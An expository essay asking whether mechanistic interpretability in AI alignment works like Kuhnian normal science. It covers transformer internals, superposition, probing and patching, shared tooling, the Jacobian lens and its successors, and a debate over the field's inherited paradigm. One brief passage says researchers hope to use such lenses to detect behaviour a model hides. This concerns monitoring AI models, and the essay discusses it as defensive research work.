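# Mechanistic interpretability as the closest approach to normal science in AI alignment

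## What mechanistic interpretability studies, and what "normal science" means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by examining and intervening on its internal parts. Much of the early work was on image classifiers, but most of it is now on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of its researchers hope it will help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values and intentions. Some people in alignment also think it is the part of their field closest to "normal science". The term comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, who used it for research that solves puzzles within an accepted framework instead of arguing over foundations.

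### Inside a transformer

The developers of a neural network choose its architecture and training process, but they do not write the procedure it follows. Training produces that procedure by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the outputs are good enough. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations, the numbers that each part of the network produces, change with every input.

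Modern language models are transformers, networks that take in a stretch of text, such as "In baseball, a bat can", and predict what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and adds information about the token's position. At this stage the vector for "bat" is the same whether the text is about sport or animals. Keller and Eisenmann explain that the vector may start with traces of both meanings and then lose the animal ones if "baseball" appears earlier in the text.

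The running list of numbers at each position is the residual stream. Every layer of the transformer reads from it and adds to it, in two steps:

h ← h + (outputs of the layer's attention heads)
h ← h + (output of the layer's MLP)

Here h is the residual stream at one position. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. At "bat", it compares a "query" vector computed from "bat" with a "key" vector computed from each position so far. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and the head adds the weighted sum of those positions' "value" vectors to the stream. In symbols, the head computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. If "baseball" gets a weight of 0.9, nearly everything the head writes at "bat" comes from "baseball".

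The MLP, or feed-forward part of the layer, works on one position at a time. Its hidden units are called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple non-linear function to get its activation, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream.

Because every part only adds to the stream, the final stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the heads and MLPs wrote. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a shared communication channel between layers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) explains that each head or neuron has its own fixed linear maps for reading and writing. A part in an early layer can therefore affect one in a much later layer without its output passing through every part in between. After the last layer, the model converts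 the stream at the final position, "can", into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. A competent model gives "hit" a higher probability than "fly".

### Features, circuits and how researchers test them

Anyone with access to the model can read all of these numbers, but they are unlabeled, and together they may carry out a procedure that no person would choose. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

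A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the fact that "bat" here means a piece of sports equipment. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) gives the common working definition of a feature as a direction in activation space that corresponds to an interpretable concept, though researchers still dispute the exact definition. The dot product of the activations with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. In the example sentence, it might consist of one head that copies the topic from "baseball" to "bat", a few neurons that respond to the combination, and a later head that carries the result to "can", where the model uses it.

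Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, say baseball, tax law and Korean script. This makes it hard to explain a network by listing what each neuron responds to. Attention heads can also be polysemantic, according to Sharkey and colleagues. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions.

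For example, suppose two neurons must represent three features. The network can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). When only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot product with the first feature's direction is 1, and with each of the others −½, so later neurons that set negative values to zero recover the right answer. When the first two features occur together, the activations add up to (½, √3/2), and the dot product for each is ½ instead of 1. This interference is tolerable as long as features rarely occur together. The first neuron's activation changes in response to all three features, so a researcher who studied it alone would find it polysemantic. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo the overlap by rewriting the activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary,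 where each item is a candidate feature.

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing what the pieces do, and validating the descriptions. Researchers rely on a few simple tests for the last step.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations. For example, a researcher could collect the activations at "bat" from a few thousand sentences, label each sentence as sport or animal, and see whether the classifier can learn the difference. If it can, the activations contain that information, but Naseem cautions that the network may not use it.

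In ablation, a researcher switches off part of the network to see what changes. If setting the suspected head's output to zero makes "fly" more likely, the head mattered. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because another head may carry the topic directly from "baseball" to "can".

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input, which here could be "In biology, a bat can". Suppose the score for "fly" minus the score for "hit" is −3 in the baseball sentence and +5 in the biology sentence (the numbers are invented). The researcher reruns the baseball sentence but overwrites the residual stream at "bat", in some middle layer, with its value from the biology run. If the difference rises to +3, the patch has closed six of the eight points between the two sentences, and most of the information that decides between the two words passes through that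 layer at "bat".

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a feature as scientifically useful only when this kind of causal evidence supports its apparent meaning. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding how a network makes decisions means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

### Kuhn's account

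Kuhn began with fields that had no normal science, which he called pre-paradigmatic. Before Newton, one school of optics held that light was particles given off by objects, another that it was a modification of the medium between object and eye, and another that it was an interaction of the medium with something the eye gives off. Each writer felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations and was fairly free to choose which observations to explain. Kuhn granted that these people were scientists, but judged that "the net result of their activity was something less than science". Electrical research was still pre-paradigmatic in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters.

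In the study of electricity, an achievement ended the debate over first principles. Some experimenters thought of electricity as a fluid and tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than any other argument to win the field over to his theory, even though the theory could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Researchers then stopped restating first principles and built special equipment for narrower and more exact work. Kuhn called such an achievement a paradigm if it was impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do.

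A paradigm leaves researchers with puzzles to solve. In Kuhn's sense, a puzzle is like a jigsaw in that it has an assured solution and rules for what counts as one. Curing cancer may not qualify, because there may be no solution. Researchers who fail at a puzzle blame themselves before they blame the paradigm, and this is often wise. For sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the theory.

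An anomaly is a result that violates what the paradigm leads researchers to expect. Researchers eventually resolve most anomalies, as they did the moon's, or set them aside without harm. A crisis begins when researchers lose confidence in the paradigm, either because the best of them have failed for long enough to resolve an anomaly or because it affects something central enough. They propose more and more rival versions of the paradigm and start to doubt even the solutions they had thought standard. The crisis ends when normal methods solve the problem, the field shelves it, or a new paradigm replaces the old one. Kuhn calls this last outcome a scientific revolution. He held that scientists never drop a paradigm until they have another to replace it.

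Kuhn used the word "paradigm" in too many senses. The philosopher Margaret Masterman, writing in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), counted at least twenty-one in his book. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn split the term in two. He called the whole set of commitments that a community shares its "disciplinary matrix", which includes formulas such as f = ma, models of what the world is like, values such as accurate prediction, and exemplars. Exemplars are the concrete solved problems from which newcomers learn the field, and Kuhn thought them the most novel and least understood part of his theory. Physics students often follow a chapter perfectly but cannot do the exercises until they see that a new problem is like one they have already solved. Research can advance in the same way. Christiaan Huygens worked out how an extended pendulum swings by treating it as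 many of Galileo's point pendulums joined together, and Daniel Bernoulli then worked out how water flows from an opening by treating it like Huygens's pendulum.

The postscript also changed the test for maturity. Kuhn now accepted that the competing schools of a pre-paradigmatic period have paradigms too. A mature field differs in having a paradigm that identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and guarantees that a clever enough researcher will succeed. He did not require researchers to agree about what the world is made of. Chemists in the early nineteenth century all worked with combining weights and constant proportions, which had become common tools through John Dalton's atomic theory, while disagreeing fiercely about whether atoms existed. Researchers can therefore argue about their field's basic unit and still do normal science, provided the argument does not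 stop them from using one another's results.

Normal science describes how a community works, not whether its paradigm is true. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy practised it for centuries with the earth at the centre. Shared instruments can even hide a discovery. In the 1770s both Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier ran the standard test for the "goodness" of air on a sample of what we now call oxygen. They mixed it with a fixed proportion of nitric oxide and measured what was left. The result was about the same as for ordinary air, so they misidentified the gas. When Priestley later used four times as much nitric oxide, almost all of the gas disappeared. Kuhn thought later theories are better than earlier ones at solving puzzles, but he saw no sense in which they come steadily closer to what is "really there".

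Karl Popper held that science advances by bold conjecture and criticism. In his essay for Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, he agreed that normal science exists but called it a danger to science. The normal scientist "has been badly taught", he wrote, and applies a technique without asking for the reasons behind it. He also disputed the history, arguing that at least three theories of matter had competed fruitfully since antiquity. Samuel Schindler, in *Normal Science*, replies that Kuhn's book never describes normal science as dogmatic. On Schindler's reading, scientists reasonably stick with a paradigm because it has worked and nothing better is available. This answers the charge of irrationality, but Popper's worry about people applying techniques they have not questioned still applies to a field whose paradigm has not yet had much success.

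### Five checks for a young field

Kuhn left no checklist, but his account suggests five things to look for in a field that may have reached normal science.

- Shared tools: different groups use the same instruments and agree on what a reading from them means.
- Shared vocabulary: the central terms mean much the same thing from one group to the next, or near enough that results carry over.
- Exemplars: newcomers learn from the same solved problems, and the solutions hold up when others re-examine them.
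- Cumulative results: new work extends earlier findings instead of starting again from the foundations.
- Agreed standards for a good contribution: researchers who disagree about much else can still tell when someone has solved a puzzle.

Tools and vocabulary are the easiest to acquire and the weakest evidence of normal science. Most early researchers of electricity read one another's work, yet their theories had only a family resemblance. Standards are the hardest to acquire because they require some agreement on what a solution looks like. Alignment research as a whole is weakest on standards, which is much of the reason its researchers so often call it pre-paradigmatic. They disagree about which parts of the problem are hard, which results count as progress, and sometimes whose work is any good.

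## The case that interpretability already works like a normal science

Mechanistic interpretability does better than alignment research as a whole on most of the five checks, and its equipment is the clearest example. In 2026 a newcomer can use free software that other groups also use to load a language model on a laptop, record and change its activations, and compare the results with published ones.

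### Shared equipment

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, a library for examining language models, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and finding plenty of software for running and training models but very little for looking inside them. TransformerLens loads an open model, stores any activation the user asks for, and lets the user edit, remove or replace activations while the model runs. With it, the ablation and patching tests on "bat" would each take only a few lines of code.

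Early versions of TransformerLens reimplemented every architecture they supported. Larson (2026) writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support for new models lagged behind the field as a result, and that any difference from the original could cause bugs. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, runs the original model and adds an adapter that gives the same parts the same names in every architecture. It supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models at launch, whereas version 2.0 had started with about two dozen model families. Automatic tests compare each adapter's outputs with those of the original model. Two groups that patch the same part of the same model should therefore get the same numbers and disagree only about how to interpret them.

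Researchers can study open models too large for a laptop with nnsight, a library that runs the same code on the user's own machine or on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a remote computing service led by Northeastern University. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes the intended routine, in which researchers develop a method on a small model at home, then send the same code to a large one. The service is free for researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or collaborator, and a browser version requires no programming. The need for it is clear from *NDIF*, a conference poster from Northeastern, which surveys 184 recent interpretability studies and reports a 40% gap on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, between the models they commonly analyse and the best systems.

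Other releases spare researchers from training their own sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for every size of its open Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, the tools cover the layers and their sub-layers, and include models that span several layers for tracing circuits. Researchers can also use the SAELens library to download a trained autoencoder with a few lines of code, so a student can start by looking at candidate features instead of spending weeks producing them.

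Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free code for drawing attribution graphs, diagrams that show part of how a model reached a particular output. Users can type a prompt into Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, then annotate and share the resulting graph. The code also lets users change the value of a feature and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts, so anyone who doubts a published circuit can repeat the test.

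### How newcomers learn the field

Kuhn thought that students learn a science by doing its exercises, and interpretability has such exercises. Callum McDougall's interpretability tutorials for the ARENA course supply problems with worked solutions. Students build GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch. They then look for induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in text, and reproduce a published circuit that picks out the indirect object of a sentence.

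After the course, students can take a problem from a public list of 200 and ask for help in an open chat group. The TransformerLens page says that problems usually remain unsolved because too few people are working on them, and that many important ones need only a small model and a free online notebook. This is close to Kuhn's description of a paradigm that leaves its followers plenty of problems to solve.

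The field also has regular meetings. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that more than 600 people attended the workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. They planned the next one, at ICML in 2026, to encourage debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches. The attendance is good evidence of a community, though the choice of topic suggests that its members do not yet agree on their goals.

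### The Jacobian lens and its successors

The best evidence of cumulative work is how other researchers use a new method. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out the concepts held at a middle layer as a ranked list of words. Within months, other researchers had reproduced the J-lens and corrected a fault in it, and Anthropic had included their correction in the next version.

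The J-lens is itself an improvement on the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. The logit lens takes the model's last step, which converts the residual stream into a score for every token, and applies it to the stream at an earlier layer. This shows what the model would output if it stopped there. The method assumes that a direction means the same thing at the earlier layer as at the last one, which is roughly true near the end of the model but much less so before that. The J-lens uses Jacobians to translate the earlier layer's directions into the last layer's before applying the final step.

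A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives how fast one output of a function changes when one input changes slightly. Take a function that turns two numbers, x and y, into their product and their sum. At x = 2 and y = 3, its Jacobian is

3  2
1  1

The top row means that raising x by 0.01 raises the product by 0.03, while raising y by 0.01 raises it by 0.02. At x = 4 and y = 1, the top row becomes 1 and 4, but the bottom row is still 1 and 1. Averaging the two tables leaves the bottom row unchanged because it is the same at both points, but the top row becomes 2 and 3, which is correct at neither point.

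For the J-lens, the inputs are the numbers in the residual stream at one position in a middle layer, and the outputs are the numbers in the final stream at that position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues compute

J = average of ∂z(t′)/∂h(t) over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

where h is the stream at the chosen layer and z is the stream at the last layer. They average over 1,000 prompts. On a single prompt, the slopes mix an activation's general tendency to produce a word with the particular use that this prompt makes of it, and averaging isolates the general tendency. To read an activation, they compute

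readout = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the model's own matrix for turning the final stream into token scores, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before it. Setting J to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives back the logit lens.

An older method, the tuned lens, also fits one matrix per layer, but trains it to match the model's final output. It therefore picks up anything that correlates with the answer, and often shows the answer instead of the steps before it. The Jacobian measures only the effect of a tiny change to the activation.

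In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens listed "arithmetic" at early layers, "nine" at later ones and "seven" later still. In another, they asked the model to think of a sport, and the J-lens listed "Soccer" before the model answered. When they replaced the activations' component along the "Soccer" direction with an equal one along the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". This showed that the model used what the J-lens had detected, which a probe alone could not have shown.

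The J-lens's makers reported that its readouts were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Either the early layers held no concepts that words could express, or the lens failed to find them. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* investigates which explanation is right. The post starts from the suspicion that errors build up as the calculation of slopes works backwards from the last layer, so that the errors are largest in the earliest layers. The R-lens changes only the rules of this backward calculation and leaves the model's outputs the same.

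Small examples show two of the changes. In many recent models, the MLP multiplies two numbers together at each hidden unit. If they are 2 and 3, the product is 6 and their slopes are 3 and 2 respectively. Multiplying each number by its slope and adding gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, which credits the inputs with twice the output they produced. The R-lens halves each share, so the total is 6. Models also rescale the stream to a standard size before each step. If everything in the stream grows by 1%, the rescaling cancels the change, so the stream's contents get no credit from the slopes. The R-lens restores the credit by treating the scaling factor as a constant. It treats part of the MLP's non-linear function as a constant for a similar reason.

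With these changes, concepts appeared much earlier. In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", "Japan" appeared at the word "sushi" by layer 2 with the R-lens, but only at layer 14 with the J-lens. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size. The R-lens team also took 30 questions of this kind and removed the directions for intermediate concepts like "Japan" from the activations. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens's directions lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens's did. So the early layers of these models do hold concepts that affect the answer, and much of the noise came from the J-lens. This resembles the case of the moon's perigee, where a theory seemed to fail until Clairaut corrected the calculation.

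Averaging also gave every text position the same weight, even though some positions produce very noisy slopes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, addressed this with the J++ lens, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They group similar activations at each layer into clusters, fit one Jacobian to each cluster, and combine the Jacobians with learned weights. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. They also use the R-lens's backward rules and filter out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer, so J-lens users can swap it in. On their tests it surfaced intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens, and they published the code, the fitted lenses and an online demo.

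Researchers outside Anthropic have also checked the original method. Anthropic shared an advance draft with one reviewer, whose team reproduced the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* notes that 25 prompts were enough and that a coding agent did the work "pretty well" from the paper alone. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* offers ready-made lenses for 36 models and invites readers to contribute more.

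Not every check succeeded. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner with an old Mac, reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The main test, recovering the model's next token, suits the logit lens, which is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting later tokens, where it should have had an advantage, so it may not work well on small, old models. Leaving out the first 32 text positions improved its early-layer results about twentyfold, but it still did worse than the logit lens. That fits Ayonrinde and Lindsey's finding that a minority of noisy positions can spoil the average.

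These researchers could build on one another's work partly because they agreed on a test. The R-lens team used the same kinds of question as Gurnee and colleagues. Each prompt requires an unstated concept, such as "Japan", and the test is whether that concept appears among the lens's top ten words. Researchers with different theories of what a network represents can all accept the score. However, the test works only when the researcher already knows which concept should appear. Safety researchers would like to use the lens when nobody knows what the model is hiding, and the reviewer rates it as more useful for suggesting hypotheses in those cases than for confirming them. One reader of the review tried using a released lens to detect hidden behaviour and found it only slightly better than a method based on counting words.

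### Comparison with agent foundations and scalable oversight

Interpretability works like a normal science largely because the networks it studies already exist and are easy to experiment on. Anyone who downloads a trained network's weights has an exact copy of it. Researchers can run the copy on the same input as often as they like and change any number inside it. Small experiments cost almost nothing, so sceptics can repeat them instead of trusting the original researchers.

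Two other parts of alignment research have fewer of these advantages. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealized agents, including how an agent should reason about a world it is part of. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. One of its main proposals is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge.

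| Check | Interpretability | Agent foundations | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tools | Public libraries, ready-trained autoencoders and lenses | Proof, probability theory and decision theory, all older than the field | Public models and question sets, though groups often design their own experiments |
| Shared vocabulary | Settled for operations such as patching, disputed for "feature" | Exact within a formal model, but "agent" varies between models | Mostly shared for methods such as debate |
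| Exemplars | A few circuits that students rebuild | A few theorems, such as those on logical induction, a way of giving probabilities to unproved mathematical statements | Debate, and experiments in which a weaker judge supervises a stronger model |
| Cumulative results | Quick for tools, as with the lenses | Theorems extend theorems, but new definitions often restart the work | New methods build on old ones, but results vary with the task and the judge |
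| Agreed standards | Good for methods, poor for explanations | Very good for proofs, poor for their relevance to real AI | Good for a judge's accuracy, poor for whether it carries over to stronger systems |

Agent foundations has one advantage over interpretability because its proofs are easier to check than any claim about a circuit, and checking them requires no access to a model. But the field has no experiment that could show whether its definitions fit the systems companies build. Two researchers can accept a theorem about an agent with unlimited computing time and still disagree about whether it applies to language models.

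Scalable oversight researchers do experiment on real models, but the case they care about is one where nobody can check the work, so nobody knows whether the judge got it right. They therefore use stand-ins. For example, they might let the debaters read a story but hide it from the judge, and ask a question whose answer the experimenters know. This gives a clear measure of accuracy, but a judge who hasn't read a story may not be much like a person supervising a system cleverer than any human. Human judges also cost money and, unlike copies of a network, differ from one another.

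Interpretability's lead is therefore largest in shared tools and in how quickly groups can reuse one another's results. It has much the same trouble with standards as the other two. Researchers agree about what is easy to measure but disagree about whether that is what matters.

### Agreement on tools and agreement on concepts

Like Ptolemaic astronomers, interpretability researchers could share tools built on a wrong concept. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, so few other groups could make an independent version. If its autoencoders divide the activations in the wrong places, everyone who downloads them will start with the same wrong pieces. If several groups then reported the same feature, their agreement would be no better evidence than Priestley and Lavoisier's matching readings were.

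Good tools do not guarantee agreement either. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss two groups, Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues, who studied the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model, though both explanations appeared valid. Chughtai and colleagues' paper appears in TransformerLens's gallery of research done with the library. Better software could help both groups measure more exactly, but the field had no agreed way to decide which explanation was better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that researchers in this position can only suspend judgement or go by their own preferences.

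## Did the field inherit a paradigm, or does it still lack one?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports that interpretability is commonly called "pre-paradigmatic", and mentions its unsolved foundational problems and the criticism it has attracted. The label can seem to fit when two groups explain the same network in contradictory ways and nobody can show which is right. But Lee Sharkey, the first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the field has never been pre-paradigmatic. He says it took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience, which studies how brains process information, and connectionism, which models thinking with networks of simple units. He calls his post "vague and handwavy", but most of the parallels in it are specific enough to check.

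### What interpretability took from neuroscience

The idea that a network represents things is old, and so is the idea that it spreads a representation over many units, which Geoffrey Hinton discussed in 1986. Today's view of features as directions builds on the idea that a network can add representations on top of one another, which Sharkey traces to Paul Smolensky's 1990 work. Neuroscientists described a hierarchy in vision, from simple shapes up to whole objects, before anyone found one in an image classifier.

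The methods are similar too. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed patterns of light to cats while recording from single cells in the visual cortex, and found cells that responded best to a bar at a particular angle. Similarly, an interpretability researcher runs a large collection of text through a model and reads the passages that activate a given neuron most. If the top twenty are all about baseball, a first guess is that the neuron responds to baseball. Neuroscientists also learn what a brain region does by burning it, cooling it until it stops working, or stimulating it with light. Ablation and activation patching likewise test what part of a model does by intervening on it.

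Sparse autoencoders have the most direct ancestor, a method called sparse coding that Bruno Olshausen and David Field published in 1996. Sparse coding rebuilds an image from a few items in a learned dictionary. Olshausen and Field wanted to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to the patterns they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, also traces sparse autoencoders to this work.

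Sharkey uses two famous neurons to compare standards in neuroscience and mechanistic interpretability. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported a cell in a human brain that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. In 2021 Goh and colleagues reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network. In both fields, showing that a neuron took part in an interesting representation counted as a contribution.

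Sharkey does not think the field was lucky to inherit this paradigm, since neuroscientists have worked with its ideas for decades without making huge progress. But Sharkey maintains that the paradigm exists: "just because we're not happy with it doesn't mean it's not there".

### Two waves and two crises

Within this larger paradigm, Sharkey identifies smaller ones that he calls waves, each with its own concepts, methods and standards. Kuhn allowed for revolutions on this scale, in communities of perhaps fewer than twenty-five people. However, he contrasted such revolutions with cumulative research, whereas Sharkey thinks normal science may consist of small paradigm shifts. By Sharkey's account, almost any field whose methods have changed over time has been doing normal science.

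The first wave ran from about 2012 to 2021 and mostly concerned image classifiers. Some people in machine learning doubted that these networks had any interesting internal structure, so finding and documenting some was enough. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, made pictures of what each layer of the classifier AlexNet detected, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the later ones. By 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues were describing features as the fundamental units of a network, joined by weights into circuits.

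Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several different things, ended the first wave. *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, by the blogger elsiejang1, gives the example of neurons that fired for cat faces, cat legs and car grilles. As far as Sharkey knows, Nguyen and colleagues were the first to identify such neurons in deep networks, in 2016, and Olah was the first to stress how much trouble they would cause, in 2018. Neuroscientists had already observed the same behavior in brain cells, perhaps as early as 1998, and called it mixed selectivity.

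*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) began the second wave by studying superposition in small networks. Sparse autoencoders followed, and researchers shifted their attention from single neurons to directions in activation space. Some of the later work looks a lot like Kuhn's puzzle-solving. For example, the early autoencoders tended to underestimate how strongly a feature was present, a problem called "shrinkage", and several groups soon proposed fixes.

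Other anomalies stayed unsolved. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, and Sharkey believes this caused many of the other problems. Some features seemed to need more than one dimension, and the theory did not explain the geometric arrangement of features. Small dictionaries missed features, while large ones split them into pieces that were not basic either. It was unclear what it meant for a representation to spread over several layers or attention heads, and attempts to use latents for practical tasks gave mixed results. Sharkey dates the start of a crisis to 2025, and calls the disappointing results of a study of such tasks by Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind the last straw. He grants that some researchers felt no crisis and were still making progress with second-wave methods. His own candidate for a third wave is parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's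 weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has since applied it to a small language model.

Sharkey counts it as a sign of crisis when researchers turn to philosophy and debate their basic assumptions, and interpretability researchers did plenty of this in 2025. But researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field debate their basic assumptions too, so we can't tell from these debates alone whether interpretability had lost confidence in a paradigm or never had a working one.

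Mixed selectivity is also a problem for Sharkey's main claim. If interpretability researchers had been working within the paradigm of neuroscience, they should have expected polysemantic neurons, or at least recognised them at once. Sharkey calls their failure to do so a "curious deviation". Newcomers to interpretability learn by studying transformers rather than brains. They inherited many of the neuroscientists' ideas, but apparently not the neuroscientists' experience of the difficulties with those ideas.

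### Objections to the inheritance claim

Adam Shai, who also works on interpretability, agreed in a comment that neuroscience lacks the right framework. As weak evidence, he noted that its framework had not taken researchers very far even though they have had an intelligent system that is easy to experiment on for some years. He was less convinced by the third wave. He replaced "parameter" with "activation" in a passage of the post and found that it worked equally well as an argument for the methods Sharkey wanted to replace. Shai also suspected that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic only mean that it currently has no good paradigm, and he asked what difference the answer would make to an ordinary researcher. Sharkey replied that he was not sure it made any, and that knowing more neuroscience might have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount.

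Another commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, TsviBT, thought the term "pre-paradigmatic" was useful, and asked what Sharkey would have people call a field with "no remotely satisfactory paradigm" for the parts that really matter. The discussion produced two answers. One was the clumsy "pre-good-relevant-paradigm", and the other was simply that "mech interp lacks good paradigms", from a reader who had already argued this in their own post.

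That reader requires a good paradigm to have strong evidence behind it, apply widely, and give people something to build on. The best candidate is the mathematical framework for transformers that Anthropic published in 2021, which treats the model as a sum of many paths and splits each attention head into a part that determines which tokens the head attends to and a part that determines what it copies from them. The framework meets all three requirements almost perfectly, but it describes the network at too low a level, much as a complete account of an animal's chemistry would not tell a biologist whether the animal has goals.

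The idea that networks represent concepts as directions does much worse, mainly because it predicts little. Suppose a researcher looks for a direction for sarcasm and finds none. The model may not represent sarcasm as a direction, but the example sentences may also have been poor, or the model may not understand sarcasm. So a failed search doesn't count against the hypothesis, even though a successful one counts in its favor.

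Superposition does better, since it applies widely and has led to much further work. But polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem. A network with two neurons could store two features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and there are no more features than neurons. Yet the first neuron has an activation of 0.71 whichever feature is present, so a researcher would call it polysemantic, even though the network has only stored its features at an angle to its neurons.

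A commenter with a background in neuroscience questioned whether interpretability inherited its paradigm from that field. Many of the concepts Sharkey lists date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI were closely mixed, so the commenter thought it a stretch to credit them to neuroscience alone. Ablation isn't specific to neuroscience either, since scientists in virtually every field turn something up or down to see what changes. If computational neuroscience had never existed, the commenter argued, interpretability would surely still have arrived at ablation, but it might have been slower to compress activations into a few dimensions and look for cycles in them. The commenter found that technique a more convincing parallel with neuroscience.

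This is a good test, but Sharkey's examples do not all pass it. Sparse coding passes easily, because researchers borrowed a particular method that neuroscientists had developed for their own purposes. Ablation fails. The two celebrity neurons are a borderline case, because the same kind of discovery impressed researchers in both fields, but that could be because both were studying neurons.

Sharkey also concedes that the answer largely depends on which larger field interpretability belongs to. He came to it from neuroscience and finds it natural to see it as a branch of neuroscience. As a branch of machine learning, he says, it "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic", because it has had to fight for recognition and for an agreed set of facts, concepts and practices.

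### One name for two communities

One more commenter asked why the story left out so much earlier research on explaining machine-learning models. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, had already described how this came about. They found that researchers used the word "mechanistic" in four ways:

- for work that finds the causal steps inside a network between input and output
- for any study of a model's internals
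- for anything produced by the community that calls itself mechanistic
- for all research on interpreting AI, especially language models

A linguist who trains a probe to find parts of speech is studying a model's internals, but makes no causal claim and may have no ties to the mechanistic interpretability community, so whether the linguist's paper counts as mechanistic depends on the definition. Some researchers want an even stricter definition, which requires the complete causal path from input to output. That would exclude most early mechanistic work, including the work on induction heads.

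Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he worked on image classifiers. Most interpretability research on images then used saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to the output, and he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from such work. The distinction made sense for images. But around 2021 he and his colleagues turned to language models, and researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been probing layers, studying attention heads and testing single neurons since about 2016. They had held a workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018.

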